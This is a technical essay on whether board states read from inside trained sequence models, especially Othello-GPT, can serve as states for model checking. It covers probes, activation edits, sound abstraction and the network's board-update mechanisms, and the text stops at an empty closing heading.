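# World states found inside trained sequence models, and whether they can serve as states for formal checking

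## What a state must provide before a model can be checked

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item of a sequence, such as the next word of a text, the next move of a game or the next turn of a taxi route. Its training data contain only these items, so a record of Othello games lists the moves but does not show the board. Yet researchers have repeatedly found that the internal activity of such networks represents the situation behind the sequence, called the world state. In the best-known case, they read the Othello board from the internal activity of a network trained to predict moves, and changed its predictions by editing its representation of the board.

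Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits, also works with states. It needs a set of states, a rule for which states can follow which, and a guarantee that the set leaves out nothing relevant. Large networks are hard to verify directly, so compact states that a network has formed itself look like a convenient place to start. They may not meet these requirements, though, because research on neural networks uses the word "state" less strictly.

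### Reading and editing a network

Most of the networks concerned are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer turns each item of the sequence into a vector, a list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that position. Each layer in turn reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, so the third move of a game can affect the prediction after the twentieth. The MLP layers between them work on each position separately. A final step converts the stream into a score for every possible next item, and the scores become probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights until the items that came next tend to receive high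 probabilities.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and none of them is labeled. To test whether it contains a particular fact, such as what is on one square, researchers record the vectors from many games and the square's content each time. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the content from the vector. If the probe does well on games it was not trained on, the vectors contain the information.

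A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher must edit the activations in the middle of a run (an intervention), let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with what the changed fact should produce. If editing the activations to change a square from empty to occupied also removes that square from the predicted moves, the network was relying on something in the edited pattern.

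### Transitions and sound abstractions

The basic object in verification is a transition system. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) defines it by the states in which a system can start and a relation that holds between two states when the system can pass from one to the other in a single step. The user adds a set of error states. A safety property then requires that no path from a starting state reaches an error state.

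Model checking settles such a question by search. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes a checker as a program that explores the state space exhaustively and, if the property fails, usually returns a counterexample, an actual run that leads to the failure. Unlike testing, which samples some runs, a completed check covers all of them. But the state space can be too large to search. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and n components with m states each can have mⁿ in combination, so engineers rarely check a large design as it stands.

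A checker can use a smaller model in place of the full one. An abstraction map, h, assigns each concrete state to an abstract state, a label that usually stands for many concrete states. Rümmer's standard construction, existential abstraction, adds a transition from one label to another whenever at least one concrete state under the first can move to at least one under the second. A label is a starting label if any state under it is a starting state, and an error label if any state under it is an error state.

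This construction satisfies a matching condition. Write Next(s) for the set of states that can follow s, and Next* for the same thing among the labels. For every concrete state s,

$$h(\mathrm{Next}(s)) \subseteq \mathrm{Next}^{*}(h(s)).$$

On the left side, we take a real step and then look up the label, while on the right side we look up the label first and then take a step in the small model. The small model may allow more than really happens, but it must allow everything that does happen.

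That is enough for safety. Suppose the real system could run from a starting state to an error. Each real step has a matching step between labels, so replacing each state on that path with its label gives a path in the small model from a starting label to an error label. If an exhaustive search of the small model finds no such path, the real system cannot reach an error. An abstraction with this property is sound. However, an error path in the small model doesn't prove that the real system can reach an error, because the path may not correspond to any real run.

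### A corridor with a drop

A toy example shows both ways of going wrong. A robot stands in a corridor with cells 1, 2 and 3 and a drop beyond cell 3. It accepts two commands, forward and back, but back has no effect in cell 1. A sequence model has been trained on logs of these commands, and a decoder maps its activations to one of three labels: "near" for cell 1, "far" for cells 2 and 3, and "fallen". An engineer wants to know whether one more forward command can send the robot over the edge.

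The command leads from cell 2 to cell 3, so "far" can follow "far". It leads from cell 3 to the drop, so "fallen" can also follow "far". A model that keeps every possible transition is sound, but it gives a false alarm when the robot is in cell 2, because it contains a one-step path to "fallen" that the robot cannot take from there.

Now suppose that, of every 100 forward commands logged under the label "far", 95 were given in cell 2. Another engineer wants each label to have one successor, so she keeps only the most common transition, from "far" to "far". The check passes, but a robot in cell 3 falls on a forward command. The matching condition fails for cell 3 because stepping and then labelling gives "fallen", while labelling and then stepping gives "far".

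| Transitions kept for "far" after a forward command | Robot in cell 2 | Robot in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible one | Fall reported as possible: false alarm | Fall reported as possible: correct |
| Only the commonest | No fall reported: correct | No fall reported: false guarantee |

The tidy model predicts the next label correctly 95 times in 100, and all its errors are missed falls. That accuracy is respectable for a predictor, but the model is worse than useless for a safety check because it gives the engineer a proof of something false. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025) states the general rule that when a small model leaves behaviour out, the answer that no error is reachable may be wrong, and when it adds behaviour, the answer that an error is reachable may be wrong.

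Engineers have a routine for removing false alarms, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow. Merging green and yellow into one label, "go", creates a path on which "go" follows "go" forever, so the smaller model no longer guarantees that the light returns to red, although the real light always does. Their program tests each counterexample against the original system. If the counterexample is spurious, the program splits a merged state to remove that path, then checks again. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, three such rounds exposed a subtle error. In the corridor, splitting "far" into cells 2 and 3 removes the false alarm at cell 2 and keeps the justified one at cell 3.

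This routine depends on two conditions that are doubtful for a trained network. One is that a finer distinction between states is available. A program contains its variables in full, but a decoder can distinguish cell 2 from cell 3 only if the network's activations differ between them.

The other is knowledge of every possible transition. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long could construct the abstract model of a program without examining the full one, and in Rümmer's setting a solver decides from the program's formulas whether any concrete step joins two labels. Someone studying a network often has only recorded runs. A transition that never occurred in those runs is missing from the small model, even if the researcher kept every transition that did occur. The missing transition can lead to the same false guarantee at cell 3, even though no one chose to simplify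 the model.

### When two histories lead to the same state

Merging cells 2 and 3 caused trouble because they allow different continuations. The Myhill–Nerode theorem (1957) uses this idea to define a state. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both.

The robot starts in cell 1, and a continuation counts as possible if the robot survives it. The histories "forward" and "forward, forward, back" both end in cell 2, so the same continuations are possible after each. The histories "forward" and "forward, forward" differ, because the robot survives another "forward" from cell 2 but not from cell 3. Distinguishing cells 1 and 2 takes two "forward" commands, since the robot survives one from either cell but two only from cell 1. Each cell is therefore a separate state. Histories with the same possible continuations form a group, and if the number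 of groups is finite, as it is here, the groups are the states of the smallest deterministic finite automaton (DFA) for the system, a machine in which each input symbol leads from a state to exactly one next state.

A state in this sense is complete, meaning that it determines which continuations are possible. It also determines which state comes next after each possible item. Suppose two histories allow the same continuations, and extend both with the same possible item a. A series can follow an extended history exactly when a followed by that series can follow the original history. The extended histories therefore also allow the same continuations, so they share a state. With complete states, each combination of label and command has at most one successor, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between false alarms and false guarantees.

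Safety can sometimes be proved with an incomplete state. The label "far" is incomplete, but one forward command from cell 1 can still be proved safe using the model that keeps every possible transition, because "near" can lead only to "near" or "far". Even a complete state can omit details such as the colour of the robot's paint, which doesn't affect where the robot can go. Merging situations matters only if they differ in a way that is relevant to the property being checked.

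Good next-item prediction also does not establish that a state is complete. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal as long as its column has room. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board. Yet with 1,000 rows, its prediction is legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are seldom full. Two different boards can allow the same next several moves before some longer series is legal on one and illegal on the other.

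Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has recovered the full automaton if it gets the set of valid next items exactly right after every valid sequence. A nearly perfect score on a test set does not meet this condition, because the score allows some errors and the test set covers only some sequences. Their compression and distinction scores therefore compare longer continuations.

### Interventions within a run and steps through time

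Interpretability research has its own formal account of when a simple description fits a complicated network. Causal abstraction is a match between a network and a simpler algorithm under corresponding interventions on both. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the idea as two routes to one destination: make a change in the detailed system, let it run and translate the result, or translate the change, make it in the simple model and let that run. The results must agree for every change in a specified set. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, under the hypothesis that it first adds two of them and stores that sum at a certain location. Give the network 1, 2 and 3, but replace the vector at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the network should produce 12 as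 well. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the general condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(M^{*}_{\omega(I)}),$$

where M is the network, M* the algorithm, I an intervention, Solve the outcome of the run, τ the translation of outcomes and ω the translation of interventions.

This resembles the matching condition for sound abstraction. Beckers and Halpern caution against merging three variables into their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. The label "far" has the same problem. But in the addition example, the network's layers turn three numbers into one within a single run, whereas a transition in model checking goes from one time step to the next. The robot carries out a command, its position changes, a new item joins the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence.

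Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that the decoded cell changes from 2 to 3, and the network's preferred command changes from forward to back. This is good evidence that the network uses the decoded cell to select a command, but it doesn't show which label the decoder will return after the next command. In a transformer, the next prediction can draw through attention on the streams at all earlier positions, so the single vector the researcher decoded need not determine the next one. Even work that borrows tools from verification may concern a different kind of step. Bisimulation is a classical technique in which a match at every step guarantees that two systems behave alike overall. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts it to steps from one layer to the next and produces a smaller network with the same input-output behaviour.

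The gap is more in what the experiments test than in the mathematics. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that abstract interpretation, an established method of program analysis, is a special case of their theory. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note that a system with feedback can sometimes be unrolled through time, which would give each time step its own variables. A causal abstraction of the unrolled system could include the transitions that a model checker needs. Researchers would still have to establish those transitions and justify the translation τ, because an alignment map chosen with enough freedom can make unrelated features appear to match.

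### Checking the world and checking the network

A check can also be about either the environment or the network. In the corridor, one engineer may check whether a forward command from cell 3 leads over the edge, which depends on the building and not on what the network computes. Another may check whether the network ever gives that command in cell 3. Guaranteeing that the robot never falls while the network controls it requires both checks.

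Vafa and colleagues define a set of valid continuations for each state of the world's automaton, and a separate set of continuations that the network can generate after each history. Two histories that end on the same board always have the same valid continuations, but the network may still treat them differently, for example by allowing a move after one and excluding it after the other. The board is then a complete state of the game but not of the network, even if a probe recovers it perfectly.

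The set of continuations a network allows also depends on a convention. Trained networks give nearly every item some probability above zero, so Vafa and colleagues count an item as possible only if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Other researchers look only at the top-ranked move and call for a rule-following model, whose top-ranked move is legal after every legal history. Either convention can support a precise claim, but a proof under one establishes little under the other.

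A world state found inside a network must therefore pass each of five tests before it can serve in a formal check.

1. Is the state readable? A probe or other decoder should recover it from activations in runs that played no part in fitting the decoder. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this criterion "information".
2. Is it used? Editing the state should change the network's output as the corresponding change in the world would. The same authors' criterion of "use" asks for this.
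3. Is it complete? Histories with the same decoded state should allow the same continuations, in the world or in the network, depending on which of them is under check.
4. Are its transitions known? For each state and each next item there should be a list of successors that leaves out none of the possible ones, however rare.
5. Is all this reliable on every input? The decoder and the transitions should hold for each history in the scope of the claim, including histories that no one has tested.

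## Othello: reading and editing the board inside a move predictor

Othello is played by two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with four discs in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. Players must place each new disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between it and another disc of their own colour. The discs trapped in every such line then change colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. Discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

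To find the legal moves from a list of the squares played, one has to work out which discs have changed colour since they were placed, and some change many times.

### A network that receives only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 60 move tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that there is a board or that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

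In games held back from training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The figure was 5.17% for a second network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To test whether the network had memorised game records, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of the game tree), and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

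The result does not depend on one architecture. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the same random games, and all of them made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When predicting two moves at once, they erred in roughly 3% to 6% of cases. The error rate also depends on how moves are chosen from the network's output. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) generated 1,000 games from Othello-GPT by sampling each move according to its probability. Of these, 115 contained an illegal move, even though the network's top-ranked move is almost never illegal.

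### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes on each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. They began with linear probes, which score each label by a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. These probes misclassified 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer.

That is a poor result. On average over a game, about 53% of squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about 26.5% of squares. Linear probes on an untrained network did slightly worse than this, and those on the trained network did only slightly better. When Li and colleagues gave the probe a hidden layer, which lets it combine the numbers in more complicated ways, the error fell to 1.7% in the best layer of the trained network but stayed above 25% in the untrained one. They concluded that the trained network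 represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) went back to linear probes on the same network but changed the labels for each square to "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means a disc of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found almost the same improvement, from about 75% to 99.5%, in a network they had trained themselves.

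The labels make such a difference because translating between them takes a multiplication, which a linear probe can't do. Suppose the stream contains a number m, which is +1 if a square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 if it holds an opposing disc. Suppose it also contains a number t, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when the product mt is +1. A linear probe can compute only a sum of the form am + bt + c. This sum must be positive when m and t are both +1 and when both are −1, and adding those two cases gives 2c > 0. It must be negative in the other two cases, and adding those gives 2c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A hidden layer can compute the product, and the probe needed one to translate the network's simple encoding into black and white.

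The attention layers also fit the relative code. Both Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. found attention heads (the units of an attention layer) that draw only on earlier moves by the player about to move, and others that draw only on the opponent's.

Part of a probe's accuracy comes from information that is easy to extract from the move list. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured this part by training a baseline on who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips. The baseline classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, compared with 74% for the linear black/white probe. With relative labels, the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the probe closed more than nine-tenths of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. It could only do this if the activations contained the results of the flips.

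Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. For someone looking for states to verify, a failed probe rules out only one set of variables in one format, and the same information may be easy to read under other labels. The choice of labels also affects transitions. With black and white labels, a move changes only the new disc and the discs it traps, but with relative labels, all the untrapped discs already on the board change labels when the turn passes to the opponent.

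### Why the relative board is a complete state

The relative board fully determines how an Othello game can continue. A move is legal if the square is empty and, in at least one of the eight directions, one or more "yours" squares in a row are followed by a "mine" square.

The labels also determine the next board. After a move, the played square and the trapped discs become "mine". Then "mine" and "yours" swap across the whole board, because the opponent is now to move. If the opponent has no legal move, the labels swap back, and if there is still no legal move, the game is over. None of these steps uses the earlier moves, so two histories with the same relative board have the same legal moves, and the same move leads from both to the same new board. Repeating the argument move by move shows that the two histories allow the same continuations.

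A black-and-white board is incomplete without the turn, because the legal moves depend on who is to play. Until someone passes, an even number of discs means that Black is to move. A pass breaks this pattern, and Cao and colleagues point out that the move records do not mark passes. The relative labels already include the turn. They leave out which player is Black, but swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move doesn't change the legal moves. The relative board still contains some unnecessary distinctions, such as those between finished games with different disc positions, since no finished game allows another move.

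To produce these labels, the network has to detect passes from the moves alone, and it does this less reliably than the rest of its task. Garg found that the network's top-ranked move was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those that follow a pass, an error rate about twenty times higher. Passes are rare in random games, so these errors barely affect the overall score. Baldwin showed in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that a similar network depends on an explicit record of the turn. When he reversed this record in an early layer, the following layers rebuilt the board from the other player's side, with some squares wrong, and the network gave high probability to two illegal moves.

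### From accurate squares to accurate boards

The 99.6% is an average over single squares, whereas a checker needs all 64 to be right, since one wrong disc can make a legal move look illegal. An error rate of 0.4% gives an average of 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 wrong squares per board. If no board ever had more than one wrong square, 25.6% of boards would contain an error and 74.4% would be fully correct. At the other extreme, all the errors could fall on a few boards that were wrong everywhere, and 99.6% of boards would be correct. If errors on different squares were independent, the share would be

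$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77.$$

Given the published average accuracy per square, anywhere from 74.4% to 99.6% of boards could be fully correct. Errors on different squares are probably not independent, because one missed flip can affect a whole line of discs. Errors are also unevenly spread over the game, as Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate towards the end. Over the 59 positions that the network can process in a full game, the average implies about 15 wrong squares in total, however they are distributed. A program that followed a game by decoding the board after each move would usually get at least one board wrong.

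### Two ways to edit a square

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one square in its activations and looked at which moves it then predicted. Their method turns the training of a probe around. During training, the activations stay fixed while the probe's weights change until its answers match the boards. During an edit, the weights stay fixed, and the vector x changes in small steps until the probe reports the desired board B′:

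$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The derivative gives the direction in which L grows fastest, so each step moves the vector the opposite way.

They ran the network on a partial game as far as the fourth layer, edited the vector at the latest move, and let the next layer run. That layer often restored part of the old board, so they edited its output too, and repeated this through the last layer. The choice of starting layer matters because the board is not yet reliable enough to edit in the first layers, and an edit confined to the last layers leaves too little computation for the move predictions to adapt.

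Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with a single addition at each layer. A linear probe has one weight vector for each combination of square and label, and its score for that combination rises as the stream moves further in the vector's direction. To change a disc on E6 from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "E6 is mine" vector to the stream. To erase a disc, they added the vector for "empty".

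Both groups scored the edits in the same way. If the edited board has N legal moves, they take the network's N highest-ranked moves and count the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. For example, if there are nine legal moves and the top nine contain only eight of them, one illegal move has replaced a legal one, which counts as two errors. Errors always come in such pairs, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of cases had no errors. For comparison, they also scored the network's predictions without the edit against the edited board.

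| Edit | Source | Average errors, no edit | Average errors, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, boards reachable in play | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient steps, boards unreachable in play | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Added vector, disc changes sides | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Added vector, disc erased | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each row covers 1,000 cases. The second row is the most informative because no sequence of legal moves leads to its boards, so no training game can have contained the right answers. Yet after the edit, the network's top predictions were almost exactly the legal moves. The network must be computing them, at least in large part, from the pattern that the probe reads.

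The edits are less precise than the table suggests, because the vectors for different squares overlap. In one of Baldwin's examples, an edit to A1 also reversed B2 in the decoded board. The network then gave low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the one the edit produced.

### Squares and colours as separate parts

A linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated facts, 64 squares with three labels each. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these facts are built from common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It also learns a linear map that turns the network's activation into a matrix B, which records which label belongs to which square. The score for label c on square s is

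$$r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe. Ordinary compression of the linear probe to the same size reached only 85%, so the saving depends on separating squares from labels. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, about 60% of the squares with the closest vectors are also its neighbours on the board.

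To edit a square, Lee and colleagues replaced its old label in B with a new one, translated the difference back into the residual stream, and added it at every layer. On 1,000 test positions the average number of errors was close to zero, even when they changed several squares together. They tried many edit strengths for each position and chose one, so the result shows that a successful edit exists but doesn't give a fixed rule for making one.

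A state made of squares and labels resembles the variables of a program, which is the form that verification tools are designed for. Lee and colleagues claim only that the network's linear directions can be factored into squares and labels, not that the network stores the board this way.

### Is there one stage at which the board is ready?

Several findings are evidence against the simplest account of these results, in which the early layers compute the board and the later layers derive the legal moves from it. If that account were correct, a researcher could take the board from one layer and treat everything after it as a function of the board.

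A probe can easily read a board from a network that does not use it. Hazineh and colleagues trained single-layer networks that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from these networks, but editing that board had no effect on the predictions. In their eight-layer network, edits to one layer at a time worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were at or near their most accurate there.

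Nanda and colleagues likewise had to edit several layers before the predictions changed reliably. They suggest that later layers still receive information about the old board from earlier ones, or that the network reverses the edit. Repeating the edit at every layer overcomes either problem, but may change the activations more than necessary. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) note this risk in their own version of the experiment in *MetaOthello*.

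The order of the computation is a further problem. After every layer, Nanda and colleagues applied their probes and the network's final step, which turns the stream into move scores. They noted the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the top N moves were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves often appeared before the full board did. The network might simply not need every square, so they repeated the test requiring only 90% of the squares, and then only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The legal moves still often appeared first.

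Late in a game most squares are full, and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move than earlier. A rough rule based on which squares are empty and what surrounds them may often be good enough. But the network still uses the board at this stage. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30, the average error fell from 1.988 to 0.112, about as low as for their test positions in general. They conclude that the network probably has several routes to a legal move, or makes a quick estimate in its early layers and corrects it later with the board. Either would explain both findings. In either case, we can't assume that the decoded board alone determines the output, because two positions with the same decoded board could still differ in what the quicker route contributes.

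In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) call an internal model causally complete if its value alone determines the network's output. Testing for this requires a cut through the computation, a set of activations that everything passing from input to output must go through. In a transformer, the vectors at all positions in one layer form such a cut. The original Othello edits instead changed the vectors at the latest move over several layers, which do not form a cut because attention can still bring in information from the unedited vectors at earlier moves.

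The 2025 paper reconciles the two by treating the original experiment as a series of partial edits to successive cuts. In each layer, the edit changes the vector at only one position. This reasonably defends the claim that the network uses the board, but it does not establish causal completeness. An edit repeated at every layer overrides whatever the other routes supply, whereas if the state were complete, those routes would have nothing to add. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that Othello-GPT relies on brittle heuristics alongside its board. They suggest that a method for editing all positions in a single layer might work better, but leave its development to others.

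Baldwin replaced the entire vector at the latest move, in one layer only, with a vector built from the board of a different game. This removes any information in that vector that his board probe does not capture. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after the fourth and fifth layers, where the network gave most of its probability to moves that were legal on the substituted board. When the replacement was made after earlier layers, the decoded board mostly reverted to the real game's board, which the network could still recover from the vectors at previous moves.

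## Othello: how the network updates its board

In Othello, the relative board and a move together determine the next board, so the game has a transition rule. An analyst who wants to check the network has to know whether it contains a similar rule, which would apply the 20th move to the board after 19 moves and produce the board after 20. A person following a game updates the board this way, and so does an ordinary Othello program. Othello-GPT cannot, because of the order in which a transformer computes.

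### Why the previous board comes too late

Attention in a given layer can read the vectors at earlier moves only as they stand on entering that layer. Suppose the board after move 19 is ready at the end of the fifth layer. At move 20, the sixth layer is the earliest that can read it, so the updated board is ready at the end of the sixth layer at best. The board after move 21 then has to wait for the seventh layer and the board after move 22 for the eighth, where the network ends. If ℓ(t) is the layer that finishes the board after move t, and each board depends on the finished board before it, then

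$$\ell(t) \geq \ell(t-1) + 1.$$

Nanda and colleagues note that a network that updated its board move by move would need as many layers as the longest game has moves. The longest game has 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe the same limit for transformers in general in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. Each new state has to be in a deeper layer than the one it replaces, until there are no layers left. Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 1*, calculated that updating move by move on a six-by-six board would take 31 layers. His network had eight, and its board was readable after about five.

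So the network recomputes the board from the move list at every position, although a layer can still use partial results from earlier moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose computation at each move is not trained to help with predictions at later moves. The myopic network predicted less well, and probes recovered much less of the board from it. In the ordinary network, information computed at earlier moves seemed to matter more as the game went on, although the measurements were noisy.

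A transformer can sometimes apply 60 updates in fewer than 60 layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can reproduce any finite automaton exactly on a sequence of length T with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. One way to do this is to merge the updates in pairs before applying them (moves 1 and 2, moves 3 and 4, and so on), then merge the results in pairs again. Six rounds reduce 60 updates to one. In Othello, a merged update is hard to represent because the effect of two moves depends on where the discs are. Three labels for each of 64 squares give about 3.4 × 10³⁰ arrangements, too many to list in a table, so a network that merges updates has to exploit some regularity of the game.

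Other architectures avoid the limit by feeding a finished state back into the network. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tests such a network on tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps. On series eight times longer than those in training, it gave the right final order 97% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an ordinary eight-layer transformer. When the state was fed back only once every four items, accuracy on series of 64 fell from 100% to 20%. Unlike Othello-GPT, such a network has a component that explicitly updates the state from one step to the next, and an analyst could try to extract that update.

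### One rule, traced through two layers

Empty squares are easy to compute in parallel because a square is empty if no one has played on it, whatever the order of the moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this calculation through the first layer. For each of the 60 playable squares, one neuron (a single unit of an MLP layer) fires when a player has just taken that square. One attention head brings in the square played one move earlier, and another brings in the square played two moves earlier. Other heads attend to all the earlier moves of one player and probably bring in the squares played in the rest of the game. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention layer.

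Colours are harder to compute. A disc starts with the colour of the player who placed it and changes with every flip, so its current colour depends on who placed it and whether the number of flips is odd or even. An attention layer can count easily, but whether a move flipped the disc depends on the colours around it at that time, which depend on earlier flips.

In 2024 the researchers behind the blank-square trace followed one part of this calculation in *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. They looked for a square whose decoded label changed between layers and found C4 in the sixth position of one game. After the first layer the probe rated "mine" and "yours" about equally likely, and after the second it correctly gave "yours". Much of the change came from neuron 421 in the second layer. When this neuron fires, it pushes the decoded labels of B4, C4 and D4, which lie in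 a line beside A4, towards "yours".

The neuron receives a strong signal from the first-layer neuron that detects a move on A4. Another first-layer neuron inhibits it if B4 is still empty, using information that three attention heads bring from earlier in the game. The result is a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if a player has just taken A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied.

The rule is wrong about Othello, because a move on A4 may trap discs in another direction and leave this line unchanged. The researchers compared the rule with what happened in 50 test games.

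| Situation after a move on A4 | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both "yours" | 37 | Fires, correctly |
| B4 or C4 empty | 6 | Does not fire |
| Both occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Fires wrongly |

In all seven games where it fired wrongly, the decoded labels of B4 and C4 eventually became correct, by the second layer in one game, by the fourth layer in four games and by the fifth layer in two. The changes from layer to layer are thus revisions to an estimate of the current board, and they need not include the boards of earlier positions. An analyst who treated the boards decoded after each layer as a series of game transitions would be recording errors and their corrections.

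The researchers estimate that the signal from A4 through neuron 421 accounts for only 20% to 25% of the change on C4 in the game where they found it. They also report that the rule does not hold for similar lines elsewhere on the board.

### Neurons for legal moves

The same group found more orderly behaviour in the later layers, where the network turns the board into move predictions. Each pattern that makes a move legal is defined by its two ends, which are the square to be played and the "mine" square that closes the line. At least one square must lie between them. The board has 1,036 such patterns.

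To find out whether single neurons detect them, the researchers treated each neuron as a classifier that answers yes when its activation exceeds a threshold. Two numbers describe such a classifier. Precision, P, is the share of its yes answers that are right, and recall, R, is the share of real cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score is high only if both of its components are high. On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 at detecting a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, these neurons covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that serve several moves raised coverage to 90.6%.

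Those are high scores for individual neurons, but a neuron with precision and recall of 0.99 still misses one case in a hundred, and nearly a tenth of the patterns had no neuron that met even the lower standard. Switching off neurons in the fourth to seventh layers also had a small effect, lowering the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and raising that of other squares by 0.03%. In the last layer, switching neurons off raised the associated move's probability by an average of 15%, so the neurons there normally lower it. The researchers suspect that this evens out the predictions, because moves in the training games were chosen uniformly from the legal ones.

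Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions with at most four on any path, to predict the neuron's activation from the labels of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The paths that end in high activation translate into a readable formula. Each path gives a condition, such as "this square is empty, the next is yours and the one after is mine", and the conditions are joined by "or".

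For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, or about 45%, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation (R² above 0.7). When Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of such neurons across several layers with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves well. Removing the neurons instead made its predictions much worse, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

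They also tested whether the formulas identify the right neurons. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it a legal move, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and switched off the neurons whose formulas matched one of them. If the formulas are right, the move's probability should fall in positions where its legality depends on that pattern (the target positions) and hold steady where it depends on the other (the control positions). The probability fell by 0.057 in the target positions and 0.031 in the control positions. It dropped below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of target positions and 1.5% of control positions. When the squares closest to the centre were left out, these shares were 7.7% and 0.76%, a ratio of about ten to one.

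This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the moves their formulas describe. But even in the target positions, the network's top predictions were still fully legal 99.4% of the time after the neurons were removed. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also predict these moves, so the formulas alone would not be the network's complete rule for legal moves.

### Can a bag of local rules be exact?

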